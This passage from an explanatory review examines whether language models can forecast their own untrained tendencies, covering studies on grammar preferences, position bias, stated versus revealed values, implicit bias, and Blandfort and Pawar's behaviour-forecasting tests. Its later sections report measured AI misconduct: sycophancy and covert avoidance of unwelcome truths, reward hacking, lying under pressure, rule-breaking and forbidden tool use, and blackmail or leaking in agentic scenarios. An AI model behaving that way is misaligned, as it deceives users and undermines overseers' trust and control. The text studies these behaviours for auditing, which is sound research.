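Song and colleagues avoided both problems by not fine-tuning the models and by comparing each one with closely related models. They studied knowledge of grammar, which models acquire in pretraining. They tested 21 open models, including several base models, from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters.

The test sentences came in pairs, one grammatical and one not. The researchers took 670 pairs from BLiMP, a standard set of grammar tests, and 378 from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. They measured the model's preference within each pair in two ways.

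The direct measure uses the probability that the model assigns to each sentence as a string of words. For sentences S₁ and S₂ it is

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

which is positive if the model is more likely to generate S₁. This is a behavioral tendency in the plainest sense, and researchers can read it off an open model without asking the model anything.

The second measure uses the model's answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" The researchers wrote eight versions of the question and calculated how strongly the model favored one answer over the other. When a question presented both sentences, they asked it with the sentences in each order and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for the first option.

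If models have privileged access to their preferences, model A's answers should correlate better with A's own probabilities than with those of a similar model B. B must be similar because A's answers will match A's probabilities better than a very different model's even if A has no self-knowledge. The most similar models in the study were copies of the same OLMo model that differed only in their random starting weights, followed by the base and chat versions of a single model, then other models from the same family.

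The researchers focused on the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed with the rest, because a pair that every model gets right can't reveal anything specific to one model. The models usually favored the grammatical sentence in both their answers and their probabilities, so they understood the questions. But a model's answers correlated only weakly with its own probabilities, never above 0.25.

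The answers also did not track a model's own probabilities any better than a similar model's. The correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models, and by just 0.03. Similarity was also measured by how closely two models' probabilities agreed. After adjustment for this, a model's answers fitted its own probabilities slightly less well than its similarity to itself would predict.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked models which of two words better continues a text. The texts were Wikipedia articles, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. The last two have no correct answer, so models have more room to differ and any self-knowledge should be easier to detect. The result was the same, and it also held among the largest models alone.

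Without training in self-prediction, the models showed no sign of privileged access to preferences that came from pretraining. But the questions were about English and did not mention the model. A model might have information about its own probabilities and still not use it when asked which sentence is better, just as a person can recognize that a phrase they often use is ungrammatical. The larger models' results are consistent with this, since their answers identified the grammatical sentence more accurately than their probabilities did. The comparison between near-identical copies also used only OLMo. Song and colleagues caution that a different setting, such as larger commercial models, might give a positive result.

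### Predicting a response without extra training

Before Binder and colleagues' study, Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) had included self-prediction in the *Situational Awareness Dataset*, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. According to Lindsey, several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, predicted their own outputs somewhat well when asked hypothetical questions. Binder and colleagues report that their self-prediction training raised the score on the dataset's "Predict Tokens" task from 0.26 to 0.41.

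In another task, models had to predict which of two equally valid rules they would follow. In an invented example, a model might see several lists of numbers in which the chosen number is both the largest and the last. It would then have to predict whether it would choose the largest number or the last one in a new list where the two differ. All the models did only marginally better than chance.

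These results are mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old, but the contrast between the two tasks is still suggestive. A rule applies to a whole class of responses, so it resembles a tendency more than a single output does, and the valid alternatives don't indicate which one the model tends to choose.

Ackerman later tested whether models can anticipate their own answers, without asking them to predict anything. He was wary of self-reports because a model trained on a lot of introspective writing can imitate it convincingly. In his Second Chance Game, a model first answers a set of science and general-knowledge questions. In a new conversation, it sees one of the questions again without its earlier answer, and is told that the answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. Sometimes the earlier answer was actually correct. To comply, the model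 has to work out what it would have answered and avoid it.

Models sometimes change their answers merely because the prompt looks different, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version, in which the message says that the earlier response was lost in transmission. The score is

(change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (100% − neutral change rate).

A model that changed 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game would score 30/80, or 0.375. A model that always avoided its earlier answer would score 1.

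Many of the models scored above zero, and newer and larger ones tended to score higher. But a model could change its answers more often without anticipating them, by choosing at random, picking an option that looks implausible, or somehow making its choice noisier. On multiple-choice questions, Ackerman checked for these strategies in the models whose answer probabilities he could see. Random choice would give chance-level accuracy on questions the model had previously got wrong, and every model with a raised change rate did better than that. A model that anticipates and avoids its first choice should often pick its second, while a model that picks implausible options should not. Added noise should make the probabilities more even.

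Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed all the checks on both sets of questions. In Ackerman's interim report on the same game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, when GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it switched to its earlier second choice 57% of the time on science questions and 71% of the time on factual ones. Picking at random from the three remaining options would give 33%.

This is better evidence of untrained self-prediction than the hypothetical questions produced, but even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. A model with no information about its earlier answer could have done better by choosing at random from all four options, since it would have changed its answer 75% of the time. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, so the results may understate what current models can do.

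The game doesn't rule out self-simulation, and it includes no other model for comparison. A model might take the message to mean that the most plausible option is wrong, start answering the question to find that option, and then choose the next best. This strategy would work without any stored knowledge of how the model tends to answer, because the option it finds most plausible is usually the one it chose before.

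### Position bias

A tendency that appears only across several responses would be a harder test. One example is position bias, the tendency of some models to favor a multiple-choice option because of its place in the list. A model that simulates its answer once might correctly predict that it will choose option A, but it would have to consider the same options in a different order to find out whether the content or the position determined its choice.

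Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured the bias in models ranging from 1.7 billion parameters to 1.6 trillion. They took questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and moved the correct answer to option A for every question, then to B, C and D. The size of the bias is the model's accuracy at the best position minus its accuracy at the worst. These are the gaps, in percentage points, for English questions without worked examples in the prompt:

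| Model | Answering directly | With "Let's think step by step" in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

All of these figures are for models with extended reasoning switched off. With it switched on, the two DeepSeek models had almost no position bias, so a model that reasons at length has little bias to predict.

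The bias also depends on the prompt and the language. Adding five worked examples raised the gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B when it answered directly, and from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. With the step-by-step instruction, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

Li and colleagues did not ask the models to forecast their position bias, nor did any other study described above. Such a study would need to ask about a particular format and language, because a model has no single position bias. It would also need a generic-subject question, because the models generally did best when the correct answer came first, and a model could correctly forecast a preference for option A just by knowing how chatbots tend to behave. The difference between GPT-5.2's results in English and Chinese would be harder to guess from such general knowledge. DeepSeek-V4's gap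 in Chinese was only 2.2 points, so a forecast based on a general belief that models are more biased in Chinese would have been too high.

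## Stated values and traits compared with actual choices

Researchers can ask a model about its general traits or values, such as how impulsive it is or which values it puts first, rather than about a single response. They can then compare its answers with its choices in many concrete cases. Economists make the same comparison for people, between *stated preferences* (what people say they prefer) and *revealed preferences* (what their choices imply).

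Researchers can compare a model's stated values and traits with its choices in several ways. They can test whether models that claim more of a trait also show more of it. They can test whether a single model acts more often on the statements it agrees with more strongly. Or they can test whether a model that endorses a principle follows it in particular cases.

### Self-rated impulsiveness and impulsive advice

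Taubenfeld and colleagues compared 25 models on four traits: empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They started with 260 questionnaire statements and kept the 155 that they could turn into advice, excluding those about reflexes such as sweating when anxious. They reworded each one to describe the advice someone tends to give. For example, a statement about putting yourself in the shoes of someone who has upset you became one about recommending that people do this.

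A language model then wrote 16 scenarios per statement. In each, a user asks for advice on choosing between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every scenario, and 2,262 remained. To test the checkers, the researchers paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%. Ten people then judged which action was preferable in each scenario.

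The models had to recommend one of the two actions in at most two sentences, and they answered each scenario 20 times. A judge model identified the action recommended in each answer. The behavioral score for a trait is the share of recommendations that express it. The self-report is the model's average agreement with the statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

For this comparison, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only scenarios in which fewer than 70% of people agreed on the better action. A model's self-report that it recommends considering the other person's perspective might be accurate even if the model advises against doing so when that person's view is harmful. Leaving out scenarios with an obvious answer makes such cases rarer.

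All 25 models rated themselves below 4 for impulsiveness, in the lower half of the scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait than other models often did not show more of it. Within single models, agreeing with a statement did not consistently go with acting on it, and for several traits the relationship was negative. Taubenfeld and colleagues interpret the negative trends as a sign that the ratings don't predict behavior, not as a stable reversal. The relationship was even weaker when they included all the scenarios.

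The impulsiveness result is striking, but it assumes that the midpoint of the rating scale, 4 out of 7, corresponds to recommending the impulsive action 50% of the time. A better reference point than 50% would be the share of people who preferred the impulsive action in the same scenarios, which could be anywhere between 30% and 70%. The comparison within models doesn't need a midpoint, so it is stronger evidence that the ratings are uninformative.

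The comparison between models is limited by how similarly the models behaved. Even where people were evenly divided, on average more than 83% of the answers from ten models, each from a different model series, favored the same action. When models differ this little, there is little difference between them for self-ratings to predict, and small errors can change how the models rank.

### General principles and particular cases

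Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models to endorse or reject a principle, then gave them specific choices to which it seemed to apply. They wrote 23 general questions about matters such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas, and put each to the models in ten paraphrases. For each question they also wrote several concrete cases. Their main measure is

D = |P(principle in concrete cases) − P(principle in general questions)|,

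where each P is the share of answers that favor the principle. If a model endorsed a principle in nine of ten paraphrases but followed it in only four of ten cases, D would be 0.5.

The average was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It varied widely by question, ranging for GPT-4.1 from 0.061 on one moral dilemma to 1.0 on one question about risk. GPT-4.1 deviated much more than Gemini on a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and Gu and colleagues conclude that context changes GPT's internal principles more deeply. The data don't support this, because both measures use only the models' answers.

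Some deviations are not really contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but refused to swerve into two. Gu and colleagues count this refusal as a departure from the principle of saving the most lives, but GPT-4.1 had endorsed sacrificing only one.

Other general questions are about people, not the model. One asked whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when choosing a partner, and GPT-4.1 answered yes. When playing a man called Peter, it chose the more attractive of two women, but when playing a woman called Kate, it chose the man with the higher income. These choices suggest a gender stereotype, but GPT-4.1's answer about people in general was not a self-report.

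A more convincing case concerns pay. GPT-4.1 agreed that employees should earn according to their contribution. When a colleague who contributed 5% less demanded an equal bonus, GPT-4.1 attributed the demand to self-interest. When the prompt cast GPT-4.1 as the employee who contributed less, it justified the same demand by saying that performance is hard to measure. The two cases differ only in whose interests are at stake, which is irrelevant under the principle it agreed to.

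### Models that reject stereotypes but act on them

Many developers train their models not to express prejudice, but this training can leave stereotyped associations from pretraining in place. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. For example, when a question invited a stereotype but gave too little information to answer, GPT-4 said 98% of the time that the information was insufficient.

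They then gave eight models a word association test. The prompt lists words such as "physics" and "literature" in random order and tells the model to write one of two group labels, such as "boy" or "girl", after each. The score is

bias = (share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1.

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no bias. In one response, GPT-4 paired "girl" with seven words, five of them from the humanities, and "boy" with seven words, five of them from the sciences. The score for that response is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. When GPT-4 had to label words as "black" or "white", it labeled all eight negative words "black" and all eight positive words "white", for a score of 1.

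The models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. They also showed bias on 19 in a related test where they had to make decisions. GPT-4 strongly disagreed that women are bad at managing people. But when it had to assign a married couple, Ben and Julia, to lead workshops on management and weddings, it tended to give the management workshop to Ben.

The associations also helped predict the decisions. When GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, an increase of 1 in its association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. GPT-4 was less biased when it considered one person at a time. It approved of women studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time, a much smaller gap than when it had to divide subjects between a man and a woman.

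An auditor who relied on GPT-4's stated views would have missed these biases. But Bai and colleagues did not ask GPT-4 to predict how it would assign workshops, and its disagreement with sexist statements is not such a prediction. The closest they came was asking it to review its own responses for bias, and it largely failed to find any.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to rate how strongly they intended to categorize words without bias, then gave them an association task in the same conversation. The researchers repeated this under different settings, such as variations of the system prompt. When a model reported a stronger intention, its answers tended to be *more* stereotyped, with an average within-model correlation of −0.59. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a bias backfire.

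Newer models still show the bias, but it can depend on whether they reason before answering. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word association test with 15 of the stereotypes:

| Model | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
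| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

As with position bias, a forecast would have to specify the setting, and a forecast based on how reasoning affects Claude would be wrong for Gemini.

### Preferences that predict behavior

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that stated preferences predicted some behaviors very well. They studied five leading models, which they do not name, and 72 entities to which a user might donate. They asked each model which entity it preferred in every possible pair and combined the answers into a ranking. The models also ranked 36 of the entities directly, and the two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92.

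The researchers then measured behavior in separate conversations, so the models could not see their earlier answers and try to be consistent with them.

| Behavior | Relation to stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among the entities | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 in all five models |
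| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities in all five models (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | More accurate for preferred entities in two models, less accurate in one, no clear relation in two |
| Completing multistep research and hacking tasks to benefit an entity | No significant relation in any model |

The correlations for advice are among the highest for any self-report about a tendency that nobody implanted. But the two questions are nearly the same. A model that names a charity as its favorite and then recommends it to a user is being consistent, which takes little self-knowledge. The refusals are more impressive, because the preference questions did not mention them and refusing is different from choosing. The models' explanations for refusing also varied with their preferences. Three of the models nearly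 always called donations to their favorite entities a personal decision, but for their least-preferred entities they also often said they had to stay neutral.

The effects on reading accuracy were tiny. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least-preferred entities to 89.5% for its most-preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Slama and colleagues could have detected only a large effect on the multistep tasks, since they tested just ten entities with five attempts per task. They suggest that training models to be helpful may keep preferences from affecting how well the models perform.

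Other experiments on effort have had mixed results. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) could use seven models' earlier choices between outcomes to predict 94% of their later ones, but the models did not reliably perform better when offered an outcome they preferred. In *Value Leakage* (2026), however, models persisted for longer or shorter at a task that led to a donation depending on who would receive the money. A test of accuracy could miss this kind of effect, because a model may try more often for a favored cause without being more accurate on each attempt.

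The null results do not show that the models described themselves wrongly, because a model can prefer one charity to another without reading more carefully when the preferred charity would benefit. Most users would hope that such a preference doesn't affect how carefully the model reads.

### Allowing models to have no preference

Most of these experiments force the model to choose, which is a problem if the model has no real preference. When Gu and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between two options in their general questions, it stayed neutral in 84% of its answers, so they excluded it from their analysis.

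In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how 24 models rank 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness and creativity. To get a model's stated ranking, they asked it which value should take priority in each possible pair. To get its revealed ranking, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which each action served certain values, and gave points to the values served by the action the model chose. In some versions, the model could also decline to choose by answering that the options were equal or that "it depends". The researchers excluded these neutral answers when calculating the rankings.

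| When stating values | In the dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May stay neutral | Must choose | Much higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May stay neutral | May stay neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

The improvement in the second row suggests that forcing models to choose had hidden some of their self-knowledge. Suppose a model strongly favors truthfulness over creativity but is indifferent between creativity and adaptability. If it must choose between the last two, its answer may depend on the wording, which adds noise to its ranking. When it can stay neutral, only its firmer preferences count, and these match its choices better. Models stayed neutral in 48% to 100% of their answers about values, so forcing a choice could add considerable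 noise.

The collapse in the third row is harder to interpret. It could mean that many models have no stable ordering of values in concrete cases, and that forced choices create the appearance of one. If so, a model's failure to report its ordering wouldn't show a lack of self-knowledge, because there would be no stable ordering to report. Mahajan and colleagues lean toward this view, describing many models' preferences as weak, undecided or dependent on context.

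Small samples may explain part of the collapse, however. Each value is compared with 15 others, in both orders and in five wordings, so it appears in 150 of a model's answers about priorities. If the model stays neutral 90% of the time, only about 15 of those answers determine the value's rank. When the model also stays neutral in most of the dilemmas, the researchers are correlating two rankings based on little data.

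A neutral answer also doesn't prove that a model has no leaning. Taubenfeld and colleagues had to forbid neutral advice because most models otherwise said that both actions were possible, but they noticed that a user could often still bring out an inclination. When told to commit, models gave the same recommendation in over 90% of repeated samples, even where people were evenly split. These leanings might be an effect of the instruction, though, and could change with the wording of the scenario.

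Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking in its system prompt and told it to follow that order in the dilemmas. This rarely brought its choices closer to the ranking, and it made the Claude models' choices fit worse. One possible reason is that the model facing the dilemma linked the actions to different values than the language model that had labeled them.

When researchers implant a behavior, such as always buying the cheapest home, they know the model has a definite tendency that it could describe. For an untargeted tendency, they have to establish this separately by checking that the behavior holds up across repetitions and rewordings. Otherwise, they may take a model's failure to describe a tendency that barely exists as evidence of poor self-knowledge. The 16 values are also imperfect examples of untargeted tendencies, because they come from principles that Anthropic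 and OpenAI have published for their models. A model may rank honesty highly because its developer trained it to say so.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

The dilemmas used by Gu and colleagues and by Mahajan and colleagues are hypothetical, so a model's answer doesn't affect what it does next. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Gu and colleagues' design for this reason. In its experiments, 20 models from ten developers had to choose one of two tasks and then carry it out.

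In one experiment, models chose between a shorter version of a task and a longer one that always required twice as much work. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. At the same length of output, most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, so a preference for writing less doesn't fully explain their choices. This aversion to tedium tended to be stronger in more capable models.

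In a second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but the researchers added 20 "leisure" questions, designed to prompt the kind of text that models write when they can write anything. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions. This may partly be a preference for good writing, because a language model wrote the leisure questions and the models favored well-written questions in general.

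The models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect size implies that, given two otherwise similar questions, a model would choose the one with the unwelcome answer only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids an awkward truth by answering a different question. However, models also labeled which questions had unwelcome answers, and their labels agreed only moderately.

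In a third experiment, the models chose between work assignments from different industries and then started on the one they chose. The researchers stopped the models after 300 tokens (short pieces of text) but did not tell them beforehand, so they had to choose as if they would do all the work.

Some of these preferences are good candidates for untargeted tendencies. Developers want assistants that will do tedious work, and they have no obvious reason to make models avoid tasks in real estate, the lowest-ranked industry. But Wang and colleagues had no base models to test, so they can't say whether the preferences come from pretraining or post-training.

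Different models share many preferences. When researchers ranked types of question by how much each model liked them, the typical correlation between two models was about 0.79. For industries it was only 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models showed no agreement or slight disagreement. When the models could write whatever they liked, 84% of the essays were contemplative. They differed more when they had free time with a web browser and other tools. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical visualizations, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

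A model could therefore describe its taste in questions fairly accurately just by knowing what chatbots like. Predicting its own choice of free-time activity would be a better test of self-knowledge, because models differ more in that choice. Wang and colleagues did not ask the models to predict any of their choices, so their study only measures behavior. They cite Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that models state nearly identical values but often don't act on them.

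### Values are not forecasts

Specific questions seem to work better than general ones. Besides the association task, Kocielnik and colleagues tested risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty about confidence. They compared ratings of broad personality traits with ratings tied to the task, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a risky card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the task-specific ratings had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior on these three tasks. The best trait ratings reached only 0.06 to 0.07. Broad traits correlate weakly with specific behaviors in people too, seldom above 0.20.

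But a model's stated intention to be careful may itself make the model more careful later in the same conversation. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the relationship between answers and behavior disappeared for sycophancy. It remained for the association task and for honesty, where behavior was more stable across conversations. Auditors usually need results from separate conversations, since a deployed model doesn't have its questionnaire answers in its context.

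Even a well-worded question about a model's values doesn't show what the model will do when those values conflict. Ratings also don't correspond to definite rates of behavior, so a model's agreement that people should think before acting doesn't show how often it will give cautious advice. These limits matter less for some implanted behaviors. If a model learned from examples that consistently favor the riskier option, its description of itself as "risk-seeking" is enough to predict most of its choices. Whether a model gives impulsive advice depends much more on the situation, so one word or one rating can't describe that tendency.

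Poor agreement between stated values and choices is therefore weak evidence that models can't predict their own behavior. Taubenfeld and colleagues could have tested prediction more directly by describing their scenarios to a model and asking how often it would recommend the impulsive action. Blandfort and Pawar asked for such forecasts, which can also show whether a model predicts better behavior from itself than from capable AI systems in general.

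## Forecasts of behavior rates compared with forecasts that ignore the model

In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar published the most direct test so far of whether models can forecast tendencies they were not deliberately trained to have. They measured how often each model showed a behavior in different situations and asked the model to forecast those rates. They compared the model's forecasts with forecasts that didn't depend on it, such as the average rate among other models. The models forecast their own behavior poorly, and they did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI systems in general.

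### Nine evaluations and twelve model entries

Each evaluation measures the rate of one behavior in each of several *conditions*, or types of situation. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer because the user objects.

| Evaluation | Behavior | A condition is | Conditions in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
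| Capability | Answering multiple-choice questions correctly | An MMLU subject | 23 |
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer under pushback | An MMLU subject | 23 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing an answer it believes wrong because it earns more points | An MMLU subject | 23 |
| DiscrimEval | Treating applicants for loans, jobs or parole differently from a 40-year-old white man | A topic and a type of applicant | 33 |
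| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | A task | 10 |
| τ² policy | Breaking an airline's rules to satisfy a customer | A task | 7 |
| τ² transfer | Handing the same customer over to a human | A task | 7 |
| MASK | Asserting something it doesn't believe when pressured to | A topic and a style of prompt | 9 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmailing someone, leaking documents or letting someone die | A goal and a threat to the model | 24 |

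Developers train against several of these behaviors, so a model's overall rate of blackmail, for example, is partly a result of that training. But developers don't try to make a model give in more often on law than on arithmetic. Correlations score forecasts of such differences between conditions, so they are a reasonable measure of how well models predict untargeted tendencies.

The twelve entries cover nine models from six companies. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each appear twice, once with reasoning off and once with a small amount allowed. The other six are small or mid-sized: Llama-3.3-70B, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3.7 Plus.

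For eight of the evaluations, the researchers used some of the conditions to choose each method's wording and settings, and kept the rest as a test set that they scored only once. They had no development data for agentic misalignment, so they used the settings that had worked elsewhere. Before scoring the test set, they wrote down 13 expected results. Nine occurred as expected, one partly did, and three did not.

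### Fifteen ways to forecast a rate

The methods differ mainly in what the forecaster sees. Some provide only a description of the situation. Others add the model's measured rates in other conditions, or the exact items on which the researchers measured the behavior. Some methods ignore the model and use other models' measured rates or forecasts. Two run the model on newly written scenarios of the same kind and count how often it shows the behavior.

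Most questions also have versions that differ in form or subject. The **generic-subject question** tests for self-knowledge by asking about a capable AI system instead of "you" while giving the same information. If a model has useful information about itself in particular, its answers should be more accurate when the question asks about "you".

The original two questions differed in more than their subject. The generic version asked about 100 AI agents instead of 100 situations, and both versions described the situation in the second person, so a model might have answered the generic question by thinking about itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person and varied only the subject of the final question between versions. With this change, across the six smaller models, asking about the model itself raised the correlation by 0.01 when the model saw a description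 and lowered it by 0.01 when it saw the exact items.

### Random error in the measured rates

A model that gives in on 4 of 20 questions in one subject and 6 of 20 in another may have the same tendency in both. Even perfect forecasts would not correlate perfectly with such measurements, so the researchers estimated a **noise ceiling** for each model on each evaluation:

1. They took the measured rate for each condition and the number of samples behind it.
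2. They simulated two new sets of measurements, treating those rates as the true ones.
3. They correlated the two sets, repeated this 300 times and averaged the results. This average is the *reliability* of the measurements.
4. They took its square root, which is the ceiling.

The ceiling is the square root of the reliability because both simulated sets contain random error, while a perfect forecast contains none. A perfect forecast would therefore correlate better with either set than the sets do with each other. If the reliability is 0.81, the ceiling is 0.90.

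The researchers excluded a model from an evaluation if the reliability was below 0.5 or if there was no variation. These criteria removed 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation. In nine of the 15, the model did not show the behavior in any test condition, so there was no pattern to forecast. For instance, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never blackmailed anyone or took any other misaligned action in the agentic misalignment scenarios.

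The estimated ceilings are probably somewhat too high, because measured rates differ partly by chance and the simulation treats all of the differences as real.

### How much of a tendency belongs to one model

The **cross-model mean** forecasts a model's rate in each condition by averaging other models' rates in that condition. The average excludes the version of the same model with a different reasoning setting.

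If the cross-model mean fits a model's behavior almost perfectly, the model behaves like its peers and has little about itself to know. Blandfort and Pawar turned this into an estimate of how much of the reliable variation between conditions is specific to one model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²,

where r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the cross-model mean, and c is the noise ceiling. Dividing by c corrects for random error, and squaring turns the correlation into a share of variation. Take a model with r_pool = 0.67 and c = 0.90. The ratio is about 0.744 and its square about 0.554, so about 0.45 of the reliable variation is specific to that model.

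The share was about 0.04 for capability and 0.10 for reward hacking. It was 0.62 for PropensityBench, 0.69 for τ² transfer, 0.76 for DiscrimEval and about 0.97 for τ² policy.

These differences make a failure to forecast more informative on τ² policy than on capability. Models mostly find the same subjects hard, so even a model with perfect self-knowledge could hardly forecast its accuracy better than one that knew only which subjects are hard for models in general. A null result for capability is therefore almost guaranteed. On τ² policy, other models' behavior did not help predict when a particular model would break the airline's rules, so access to their own dispositions, if models had it, should have helped most there.

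However, the τ² figure is among the least certain, because it rests on seven conditions. The cross-model mean correlated with τ² policy violations at +0.32 on the development set and −0.09 on the test set, so the model-specific share could be well below 0.97. The models also saw only the start of each customer conversation. DiscrimEval is a better test of self-knowledge, since it has 33 conditions, a large model-specific share, and items that the models could see in full. When shown those items, models reached a correlation of +0.26 whether they were asked about themselves or about AI systems in general.

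Blandfort and Pawar treat the share as an upper limit on a model's possible self-knowledge, since a model may have stable quirks that it cannot report. The share would be smaller if the comparison models were more similar to one another, because they would then explain more of each model's behavior. Overestimating the noise ceilings makes the share larger.

### Forecasting when Llama will give in

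Llama-3.3-70B's forecasts for sycophancy show how the methods differ. To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave the model up to 20 questions in each subject. When it answered correctly, a simulated user insisted that a different option was right.

Llama saw only a description of this exchange and gave its constant forecast of 0%. It also answered 0% for Blandfort and Pawar's example subject when they asked about a capable AI assistant.

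They then showed Llama the actual items, including the user's objection, and asked for the probability that it would give in on each one. Averaging these answers by subject produced forecasts with a correlation of +0.20. The average rate at which other models gave in on each subject was a better predictor, with a correlation of +0.37.

### Results across all models

Averaged over all the scored combinations of model and evaluation, the correlations were:

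| Information available | The model, about itself | The model, about AI systems in general | Without asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 (other models' forecasts about themselves) |
| The model's rates in other conditions | +0.19 | not tested | +0.28 (a separate model given the same record) |
| The exact items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 (other models' answers about themselves) |
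| Other models' measured rates | not applicable | not applicable | +0.53 (cross-model mean) |

Asking a model to estimate its rate of a behavior from a description, as an auditor might before deployment, gave almost no information about the pattern of its behavior. Asking which of two situations was more likely to produce the behavior worked better, with a correlation of +0.22, perhaps because the model doesn't have to attribute a particular rate to itself or because comparisons are easier than estimates.

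Models forecast better when they saw the exact items, but the median model still reached only about 27% of its noise ceiling. Explaining how the researchers would measure the behavior, without showing any items, didn't help, so the improvement came from the content of the items. To check whether the descriptions had led models to imagine a different kind of situation, the researchers also ran the models on new scenarios written from the descriptions. The forecasts usually fit behavior in these scenarios no better than behavior in the original evaluation, though DiscrimEval was an exception.

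The cross-model mean has a large advantage over the other methods because it uses measurements from the same conditions that the model has to forecast. The researchers don't treat it as a standard that self-predictions must beat. The mean is useful to an auditor when someone has already tested similar models in the same situations, but it can't show what is unusual about a new one.

Running the model on new scenarios was the most expensive method and reached only +0.14 overall, but it reached +0.56 on agentic misalignment, the highest result of any method there. Showing the scenario writer the original prompts reduced this to +0.27. The resulting scenarios copied the format of an email inbox but rarely recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave. An auditor may therefore learn more about rare, serious misconduct from a simple simulation than from any question, though the +0.56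 comes from one evaluation and seven model entries.

### Whose behavior the answers fit

Averaging may explain part of the gap between the +0.35 for other models' answers and the +0.24 for a model's own. One model's answers contain random errors and odd judgments that tend to cancel out in an average of many models. A group could therefore forecast a model better than the model forecasts itself, even if that model had some information the others lacked, so the gap may be weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks.

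Blandfort and Pawar's other test avoids this problem by using one model's forecasts at a time. They correlated model A's forecasts about itself with A's measured behavior, then with each other model's behavior. If A's forecasts contain information specific to A, they should fit A's behavior best. When models saw the exact test items, their forecasts correlated at +0.27 with their own behavior and +0.25 with other models' behavior, a self-advantage of +0.02.

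This small advantage is especially informative because most of the comparison models are not close relatives. Lindsey notes, in discussing the work of Song and colleagues, that models tend to predict similar models better, so even a model without privileged access could have shown a self-advantage here. On the development data, the advantage was concentrated in PropensityBench and capability. In the test, it was −0.11 and +0.03 on those two evaluations, so the expectation that it would be concentrated there again was one of the three that failed.

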